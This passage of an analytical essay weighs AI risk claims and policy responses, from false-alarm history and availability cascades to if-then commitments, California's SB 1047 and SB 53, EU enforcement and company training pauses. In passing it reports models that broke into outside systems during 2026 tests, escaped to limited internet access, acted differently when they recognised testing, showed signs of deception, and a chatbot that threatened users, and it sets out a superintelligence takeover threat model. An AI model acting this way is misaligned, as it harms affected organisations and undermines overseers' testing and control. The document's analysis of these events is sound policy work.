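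The study's title slightly overstates this evidence. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones. Five headlines also influence readers much less than years of news coverage.

Survey participants can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a legislative committee that spends a day on human extinction can't spend that day on deepfakes. To find out whether legislators or research funders have neglected present harms, researchers would need to count hearings and grants on each subject before and after 2023. They would need to compare total hours as well as shares. If a committee used to spend ten hours a year on AI, all on present harms, and now spends 30, half of them on catastrophe, the share for present harms has halved but the time has risen from ten hours to 15.

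A later study suggests that warnings of extinction may be too weak to crowd out many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public pressure. They say people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't see how the story relates to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. This is useful to campaigners, but a message's effect on an audience is not evidence that it is true. Campaigners who choose messages by their effect could exaggerate job losses as easily as the risk of extinction.

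### Could many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the division between present harms and existential risks. People who warn of extinction usually imagine what she calls a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. She proposes that a catastrophe could also be accumulative, with many smaller disruptions weakening institutions over the years until a shock that a healthier society could have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

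The mechanism depends on connections between systems. When one power station fails, others must carry its load and may fail too. Harms from AI could spread similarly if one system relied on another's mistaken output. Harms could also reinforce each other. For example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with still more surveillance. Kasirzadeh's main illustration is an imaginary 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids.

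If she is right, reducing fraud or surveillance today also reduces existential risk, and the two sides of the attention dispute have less to argue about. However, her scenario shows only that such a collapse is conceivable, and her argument depends on damage outpacing recovery. Suppose each shock reduces a society's ability to cope by five points out of 100, and the society regains four before the next one. After 50 shocks it has lost half of that ability, but if it regained all five points each time, the losses would not accumulate.

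Researchers could look for signs that harms are accumulating, such as whether trust in phone calls fails to return after a wave of voice-cloning fraud. Without evidence of accumulation, a long list of present harms does not show that society is approaching collapse.

### How often have past warnings been false?

People who dismiss warnings about AI often point to earlier scares. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that had been called false alarms about health or the environment, and judged that only four fitted their definition. These were the 1976 US vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on saccharin, US regulators' reluctance to approve food irradiation, and the extra maize that American farmers planted in 1971 against a blight that did not return.

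About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. For example, a US government assessment found that acid rain had damaged mountain forests, though some critics of regulation had dismissed the threat. In another third, the evidence was still unclear. In most of the rest, either no regulator had acted on the alarm or critics had considered only one of several dangers.

Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 alleged ones, but this doesn't show how often warnings prove false, because their sample didn't cover all warnings. Most of their cases came from a few works, several by critics of regulation. They also counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and scientists had later become highly confident that the risk did not exist. Leaving out the unclear cases and counting only the real risks and the four false alarms gives about 4 in 33, or 12%. Later research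 can also clarify the unclear cases. The review classed brain cancer from mobile phones as unclear, but researchers commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded in 2024 that phones probably don't cause it.

The definition also excludes some of the false alarms that matter most in public debate. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Much larger studies found no link. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, but Hansen and Tickner did not count the case because no government restricted the vaccine. The European Environment Agency concludes that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but the review better supports the narrower conclusion that many famous examples of false alarms are poor ones.

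New media have repeatedly caused alarm. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared many of them to alcoholics. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes four stages that recur with each new medium. People become worried about a technology that is spreading quickly. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they treat the technology as unlike anything before it. Before they have useful results, attention shifts to a newer technology and the cycle begins again.

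If people worry about every popular new medium, as Orben's account suggests, then parents' widespread worry about chatbots is weak evidence that chatbots harm children. But her account doesn't show that the worries are wrong, and her main complaint is that research has been too slow to guide policy. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, listed earlier inventions that had alarmed parents, including the telephone, the comic strip and the car. But road crashes have since killed more than three million Americans.

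False alarms are also hard to count because a warning that leads people to prevent a harm can look false afterwards, as the Year 2000 computer problem shows.

### When caution does harm

The 1976 swine flu campaign shows how a precaution can hurt people. That January, a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole US population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the campaign in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people but fewer than one in a million others. At those rates, 40 million people would have had 200 to 400 cases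 with the vaccine and fewer than 40 without it.

Ford's advisers had good reasons to worry, since every new flu strain they knew of had caused a major epidemic. Their mistake was to treat vaccination as almost free of risk. Many of the scientists Ford consulted thought there was little to lose. One member of an advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the committee seems never to have discussed the idea properly. Some officials reasonably objected that distribution would take too long in an epidemic. Evidence that the virus was mild also had little effect on the plan. When British researchers infected six volunteers, only four became ill, all with minor symptoms.

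Warnings about excessive caution can also go too far. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, Japan stopped its other reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people then used less energy and more died in very cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. The comparison extrapolated their results to the whole country, according to a summary published under the same title by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The summary attributes 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and projects 130 from radiation, so most of the accident's toll also came from a precaution. The abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, still reports the deaths in cold weather but omits the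 comparison.

### How debate drifts away from the evidence

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran, describes one way a weak claim becomes common knowledge. It starts from the finding that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. The more people discuss a danger, the easier it is to recall, and the more plausible it seems to the next person who hears of it.

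Sensible people can take part in such a cascade. Suppose each person has one piece of evidence about whether a product is dangerous, and each piece is right 70% of the time. The first two people find signs of danger and say so. The third finds a sign of safety, but weighs it against the other two and reasonably agrees that the product is dangerous. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have agreed either way, and everyone after that is in the same position. So a thousand people can agree based on the evidence of only two. If the product is safe, there is a 9% chance that the first two people are both misled. The same process can also convince people that a dangerous product is safe.

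Kuran and Sunstein add that people sometimes repeat a view to protect their reputations. A researcher may play down doubts about a risk to avoid seeming callous, or play down worries to avoid seeming gullible. Activists, companies and officials who understand this can deliberately start a cascade by publicising a well-chosen case.

Claims can also become more definite as people repeat them. For example, Dario Amodei gave a vague estimate of 25%, and a later report restated it as a chance of human extinction.

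News coverage contributes to the problem because unusual and violent events make better stories. In 1979, the psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared coverage in two American newspapers with mortality statistics. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as murderers did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about murder as about disease. With AI, a story about extinction may likewise attract more readers than one about a slow fall in junior hiring.

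People on every side also have something to gain. A company may benefit if investors believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, as the *Nature* editors suggested. A company whose product faces regulation may benefit from doubt about the harm, and some have funded efforts to create that doubt. Campaigners need donations and attention, which alarming messages can bring in. Academics' careers depend on the importance of their subject, whether they study extinction or bias.

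A speaker's vested interest is a reason to check a claim but not to reject it. Brauner and Chan point out that most signatories of a well-known 2023 statement on extinction were academics who did not work for industry, so the suggestion that it was an industry ploy poorly explains why they signed. The *Challenger* engineers who warned against launching worked for the company that made the faulty part. They were right, but managers overruled them under pressure from a customer that wanted to launch.

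### What worries the public?

Polls suggest that most people are more concerned about AI's effects on everyday life than about extinction. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. About half expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships.

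In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions of the three groups in its panel.

| Expected effect of AI on the United States over 20 years | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive overall | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| People become better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| People become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |

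The experts were more optimistic than the public overall, but just as worried about relationships. Experts know more about AI, but they may also be inclined to like it, and few of them have studied friendship, so the differences between the groups shouldn't all be attributed to public ignorance. The answers are expectations, and none of the three groups has a record of accurate 20-year forecasts on such questions.

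### Does admitting uncertainty cost a speaker trust?

Speakers may exaggerate because they fear that an honest range will make them sound weak. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a single figure, such as one for unemployment, and others also read that it was uncertain. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

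In a 2020 review of earlier experiments, Gustafson and Rice found that reports of scientists disagreeing tended to reduce belief and trust, while error ranges had neutral or positive effects. AI forecasts often involve both disagreement and error ranges. The BBC experiment also concerned official statistics, which most readers have no strong feelings about, so its results may not carry over to a forecast of mass unemployment. Even so, they suggest that a speaker who says "between 5% and 20%" will lose less trust than many fear, and will probably keep more than one who says only that nobody can be sure.

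### Testing an alarming claim and a dismissive one

A reader can put the same questions to any claim about harm from AI:

- What measurable event does the speaker predict, and by what date?
- What would cause the harm, or prevent it?
- How probable does the speaker think it is?
- How does the prediction compare with life without AI?
- What evidence would change the speaker's mind?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Such an event would be unmistakable, but they give no date because they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the timing. The comparison with a world without AI is also simple, since few other causes could kill everyone this century. It is harder to weigh their proposed remedy, a worldwide halt, against the medical and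 other benefits it might delay.

Those who warn about superintelligence argue that developers train a system to behave well but can't choose what it ends up wanting. They conclude that a superintelligent system would pursue aims nobody intended and take the resources people need to live. In the break-ins during tests in 2026, models pursued their tasks recklessly, which supports a small part of this argument. But Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals of their own.

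The weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is its near-certainty, because small doubts about each step of an argument add up. By comparison, the median expert in the LEAP survey sees a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough to win, so good behaviour by weaker systems would hardly reassure them. That could be true, but it leaves few observations that could count against their view before it was too late. They offer a good reason to investigate the danger, but their confidence is alarmist.

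El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the idea of existential risk mainly distracts people from surveillance and the concentration of economic power. He says that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since I. J. Good described one. But for most of those years no machine could do any AI research, so the absence is weak evidence against one. He does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

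El Louadi doubts that AI progress will become a self-sustaining explosion because people, not models, control the design of AI systems and because progress is becoming more expensive. As evidence of the rising expense, he notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But a test score can't exceed 100%, and a rise from 90% to 93.6% removes 36% of the remaining errors, slightly more than a rise from 50% to 66.1% does. Less than a year later, METR tentatively concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That is still far from a self-sustaining explosion, but it is the kind of early sign he said was missing.

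He is no more careful about present harms. He classes worker displacement as an observed harm and cites more than 300 million jobs "at risk", but that figure is a prediction, and it does not show how many of those jobs would have disappeared without AI. He also says that fear of a future apocalypse makes the public accept present harms, although seven months earlier, Hoes and Gilardi had found no consistent sign of this.

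El Louadi explains what would change his mind better than Yudkowsky and Soares explain what would change theirs. He thinks a catastrophe would require sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that developers cannot fix. Researchers can look for the first two in advance, but anyone who waits to observe the third will learn of it too late. His paper fairly challenges claims of certain doom, but treating a danger as science fiction because nobody has seen it yet is complacent.

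## When should policy act on harms that have not yet been seen?

Bengio and colleagues write that AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. They call the resulting policy problem the evidence dilemma, because acting early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, applied to a technology that changes within months.

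The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which 40 experts published in July, puts more weight on the danger of acting too late. It warns that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need for major decisions, it may be too late to make them. The panel has no mandate to recommend policies, but António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *'The science is here'*.

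The panel also found that governments and companies use dozens of tools to govern AI but rarely measure whether they work. A policymaker may therefore not know whether a harm is coming or whether a proposed rule would prevent it.

### How much evidence should a law need?

In September 2024, days before California's governor had to decide on a bill about the most capable AI models, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, because major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk and build early-warning systems, and proposed a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree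 about the chance of a large AI-assisted cyberattack could then agree on what to do if models reached a certain level of hacking ability.

The statement doesn't define "highly committal", so its standard is hard to apply. A ban on releasing a model clearly qualifies and a requirement to publish test results probably doesn't, but people could disagree about a requirement to pass a test before release.

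Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting too high a standard of evidence can stop the evidence from appearing. They argue that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to publish. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study the effects that are easiest to measure, and many have worked for or taken money from the companies that regulation would affect. A clean safety record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

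Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. As of February 2025, the United States, Britain and Canada had each fully met only one of these goals, by setting up a government AI institute.

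The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest, because Bommasani and colleagues also saw value in transparency requirements. In 2025 several of them co-wrote a paper in *Science* arguing that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Bommasani acknowledged in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that people have used the demand for evidence to block regulation.

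Views still differ on how much process rules cost. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some companies doing unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks from AI. That is probably right for registering a large model, but a small developer might have to hire lawyers to comply with all 15 goals. Reports that nobody checks could also give false reassurance.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

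Casper and colleagues print three quotations that call for more evidence before the government acts, and with the topics removed, it is hard to tell which is which. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer opposing action on climate change, and the third from members of Congress who opposed California's AI bill in 2024.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes what tobacco and energy companies knew about the harms of their products. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to a later study, while the company publicly called such projections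 speculative.

The best reply is that these industries were denying evidence that already existed. The US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, a year before the doctor's testimony. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause mass casualties. The same call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic in one debate and a fair description of the science in another. Focusing on tobacco and climate also leaves out cases where doubters were right, such as the 1976 swine flu campaign. The California report itself says it does not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies.

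The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that companies often know things about their products that outsiders can't find out, whether or not they intend to deceive anyone. For example, Anthropic discovered in its own records that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure but a much weaker one for restricting what companies build.

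### Does a simulation count as evidence?

The California report began with a request from Governor Gavin Newsom. It argues that evidence should include modelling, simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail and comparisons with historical cases, as well as observed harms. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

The nuclear example makes prediction look easier than it is for AI. Physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a more capable AI system will do. Climate modelling is a fairer comparison, because its projections were uncertain but people could later check them against measured temperatures. Simulations of AI deserve weight to the extent that earlier ones matched what happened outside the laboratory.

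The lessons of historical comparisons depend on who chooses the cases. The report's three main cases are tobacco, energy and the early internet, and in all of them governments acted too late. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. Researchers had known for years about the kind of weaknesses it exploited, but by the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was hard to change. The report also briefly describes successful rules on pesticides, buildings and seat belts. These cases show that early rules can help and that delay can be harmful, but not how often early rules prove unnecessary.

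### Acting now or waiting for the harm

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L. A government can act now, at a cost C, and avert a share a of the loss. Or it can wait and pay C only if the harm appears, but it will then avert a smaller share b, because some of the damage is already done. The expected costs are:

Acting now: C + p(1 − a)L

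Waiting: p[C + (1 − b)L]

Acting now is better when C(1 − p) < p(a − b)L. The left side is what the government can expect to save by waiting, since it pays nothing if the harm never comes. The right side is the extra damage it can expect from acting late.

Suppose C is $5 billion, L is $1,000 billion, a is 0.6 and b is 0.2. Then acting now is better if p is above 5/405, or about 1.2%. If p is 1%, acting now costs $9 billion on average and waiting costs about $8 billion. If p is 5%, acting now costs $25 billion on average and waiting costs about $40 billion.

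| Change to the example | Acting now is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| The measure costs $50 billion, not $5 billion | 11% |
| The measure costs $0.1 billion | 0.025% |
| Late action averts 50% of the loss, not 20% | 4.8% |
| Late action averts nothing | 0.8% |

People who agree on the probability of a harm can therefore still disagree about policy if they disagree about how much late action could achieve. Banks can tighten their checks after a first wave of voice-cloning fraud and prevent most of the later losses, but much less may be possible after the release of an engineered virus. When estimates of p differ a hundredfold, as they do for extinction, the calculation is most useful for cheap measures that would be worthwhile even at the low estimates.

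### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the harm itself is the first warning. Suppose instead that a test gives a warning in 80% of cases where the harm is coming, and a false alarm in 10% of cases where it isn't. Acting on a warning averts 55% of the loss, slightly less than acting now. If no warning comes, the government acts when the harm appears. Ignoring the cost of the test, this policy costs 525p + 0.5(1 − p) billion dollars on average. It is better than waiting for the harm if p is above about 0.2%, and better than acting now if p is below about 3.6%. Between those values, the government should prepare the measure and act early only if the test gives a warning.

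C must also include the benefits that people lose. If a safety rule delayed a useful medical system and patients lost benefits worth $20 billion, C would rise from $5 billion to $25 billion and the threshold would rise to 5.9%.

Irreversible outcomes are a reason to act at lower probabilities. After human extinction, nobody would be left to act late, so b would be zero, and nobody could correct the mistake or learn from it. People disagree about whether any finite L can represent such a loss.

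Rules can also be hard to reverse. Companies build their procedures around them, officials' jobs come to depend on them, and large firms may like rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. If the measure costs $5 billion a year and an unnecessary one would take ten years to repeal, C is $50 billion and the threshold is 11%. An expiry date would reduce this problem by ending the rule unless legislators renewed it, though they might also let a useful rule lapse.

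### The precautionary principle

Many people would rather decide under uncertainty with a general rule than with invented numbers. The best-known rule is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of "full scientific certainty" should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version, the 1998 Wingspread Statement by a group of scientists and campaigners, says that people should take precautions when an activity threatens harm, even if the science isn't settled, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof.

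The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises the strong version in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepts the weak version, since people sensibly take precautions against uncertain dangers all the time, but argues that the strong version forbids every option because regulation creates risks too. A strict rule on AI could delay a treatment that would save lives, just as Japan's nuclear shutdown seems to have led to deaths in cold weather. Sunstein thinks people find the strong version helpful only because they notice some risks, usually the vivid or new ones, and overlook others.

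When nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophe, Sunstein thinks it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as this doesn't sacrifice too much or create equally grave risks. For AI, the choice depends on which worst outcomes people include. Someone who fears losing control of AI will want to slow down, while someone who fears that an authoritarian state will build it first may want to speed up.

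His criticism is a good reason to count the costs and risks of a safeguard, and the calculation above includes both. But the criticism does not justify waiting by default, because waiting also has risks.

### Incident reporting and disclosure

Governments can also choose measures that are useful over a wide range of probabilities of harm. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) suggest matching the response to how fast a harm spreads and whether people can reverse it. They recommend quick containment for frequent, fast-moving harms and sustained monitoring for slow ones, such as effects on jobs. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend tests before deployment, thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

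Incident reporting works best for harms that happen repeatedly, such as fraud, or that have smaller precursors. Since 1976, American pilots have reported near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, so airlines can learn from a mistake before it kills anyone. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

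Reporting can't prevent a catastrophe that comes without precursors. It also fails when companies don't notice an incident or prefer not to record it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault can later help the other side in court. Unless the law requires such records, a company may be safer not writing them. Whistleblower protections help only if an employee knows about the problem.

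### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment specifies in advance what a developer must do if a model reaches a certain capability, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls a "tripwire capability". Such commitments suit dangers that depend on a skill researchers can test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. A company could release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The company would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

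Transformer argued in 2024 that if-then commitments could satisfy both sides of the evidence debate. Companies have to do little more than plan and test unless dangerous capabilities appear, in which case the safeguards are ready. The blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues wanted would work in much the same way.

Some evidence suggests that the approach can work. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its own framework because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold, which the company had set below the level of hacking ability it considers critical. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks that year, though most such measures remain voluntary.

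If-then commitments depend on the tests, and some models now behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Suppose this cuts the share of real dangers that the test catches in the example above from 80% to 40%. Relying on the test is then better than acting now only if p is below about 1.7%, compared with 3.6% before. These commitments are also of little use for harms that have no clear trigger, such as a gradual fall in hiring.

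Companies may also change a threshold when a model reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical commitment from 2020 to pause development if AI showed signs of deception. Models have since shown such signs in laboratory tests, and development continued. This is a fair warning, although nobody had made that commitment, and researchers may have had good reasons to conclude that the early signs were less dangerous than they sounded. To distinguish learning from making excuses, a company could state in advance what evidence would justify changing a threshold and let an outsider judge whether that evidence exists.

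### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators are most useful where a developer has the relevant evidence and a reason to play it down. They can check dangerous capabilities, security and whether a company keeps its commitments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them.

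Bank examiners also show how evaluators can fail. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, supervisors at the Federal Reserve had found serious weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. METR has no legal power to make Anthropic fix anything. Because access is voluntary, the company can also end it, and evaluators who want to keep it may soften their criticism. Few people are qualified to do the work, and the UN panel describes the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic".

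### General resilience

Resilience means reducing the damage from a disaster, whatever its cause. Vaccines and disease monitoring help against natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones, and prompt software updates help against human hackers as well as AI. Resilience is therefore a good choice when forecasters are unsure which harm will come. If a $5 billion cybersecurity programme would save $4 billion by preventing ordinary attacks, its net cost would be $1 billion, and acting now in the earlier example would be better at any probability above about 0.25%.

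Resilience tends to fail from neglect, because each firm pays for its own protection while others share the benefit, and budgets shrink when nothing goes wrong. Replacing old equipment in hospitals and power stations can also take years. Above all, resilience helps people withstand a shock and recover, so it would offer little protection against a superintelligent system that could defeat every defence.

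### California's two attempts

SB 1047, the bill that California's governor was considering in September 2024, applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The bill left most of the details to the companies, so it was close to a legally binding if-then commitment.

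Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but said its approach had to be based on empirical evidence. He also objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. This second objection was a fair criticism of the bill's design, but not a reason to wait for harm. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on cost and size as perhaps the only workable option until governments can evaluate models themselves.

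Some of the missing evidence arrived soon after the veto. Anthropic added its safeguards to Claude Opus 4 eight months later, and the California report said in June 2025 that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown. No catastrophe occurred in the meantime, but the period was too short to show much about whether waiting was wise.

In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which mostly follows the evidence-producing approach. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. It has no general ban on releasing dangerous models.

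SB 53 defines an incident too narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so companies may not have to report a break-in like those of 2026, which hurt nobody. A reporting system should collect near misses of this kind. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year.

### The European Union and the US Congress

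The European Union has stronger powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, 3% is about $2 billion.

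The break-ins during testing may be the first real test of these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU may be unable to act on an accident during a product's development, even though it can punish a company for a dangerous product.

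Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations without binding federal safety standards | Companies may not know in advance what the regulator will accept |
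| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | An approval rule for releases would come too late for accidents in development |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some harms, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The 18-month delay before most of the SAFE AI Act takes effect is long for AI. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. This favours setting up the regulator early and letting it adjust the technical thresholds.

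Deciding whether to block a model will require difficult judgements whichever bill passes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks disputed decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers them to leaving the choice to companies, which have a financial interest. Courts and legislators would also need to watch for a regulator that is too cautious, since regulators get blamed for disasters but seldom for keeping useful products off the market.

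### What did the company pauses achieve?

AI companies also slowed some of their work in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses gave engineers time to repair containment, but OpenAI made them after something had gone wrong.

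Anthropic's delay was more precautionary. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. No incident prompted the decision, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

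Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay is shorter than six weeks because research continues in the meantime.

A better measure of the pause may be what Anthropic does with the time. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. In six weeks, 100 people do about 12 person-years of work. This could increase a, the share of the loss that safeguards avert in the earlier calculation, even if the pause barely delays the harm. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it will.

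Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

| Waiting period | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all office work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
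| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that a company would keep using its previous AI model during the wait, and that this model is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures don't independently support Lifland's. All of the estimates assume that AI will soon automate its own development. If it doesn't, the rule would have smaller drawbacks than its critics fear, but it would also prevent less harm.

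A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. Two companies might both prefer to slow down together, yet each gains customers by continuing, whatever the other does. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described this pressure and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow progress. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

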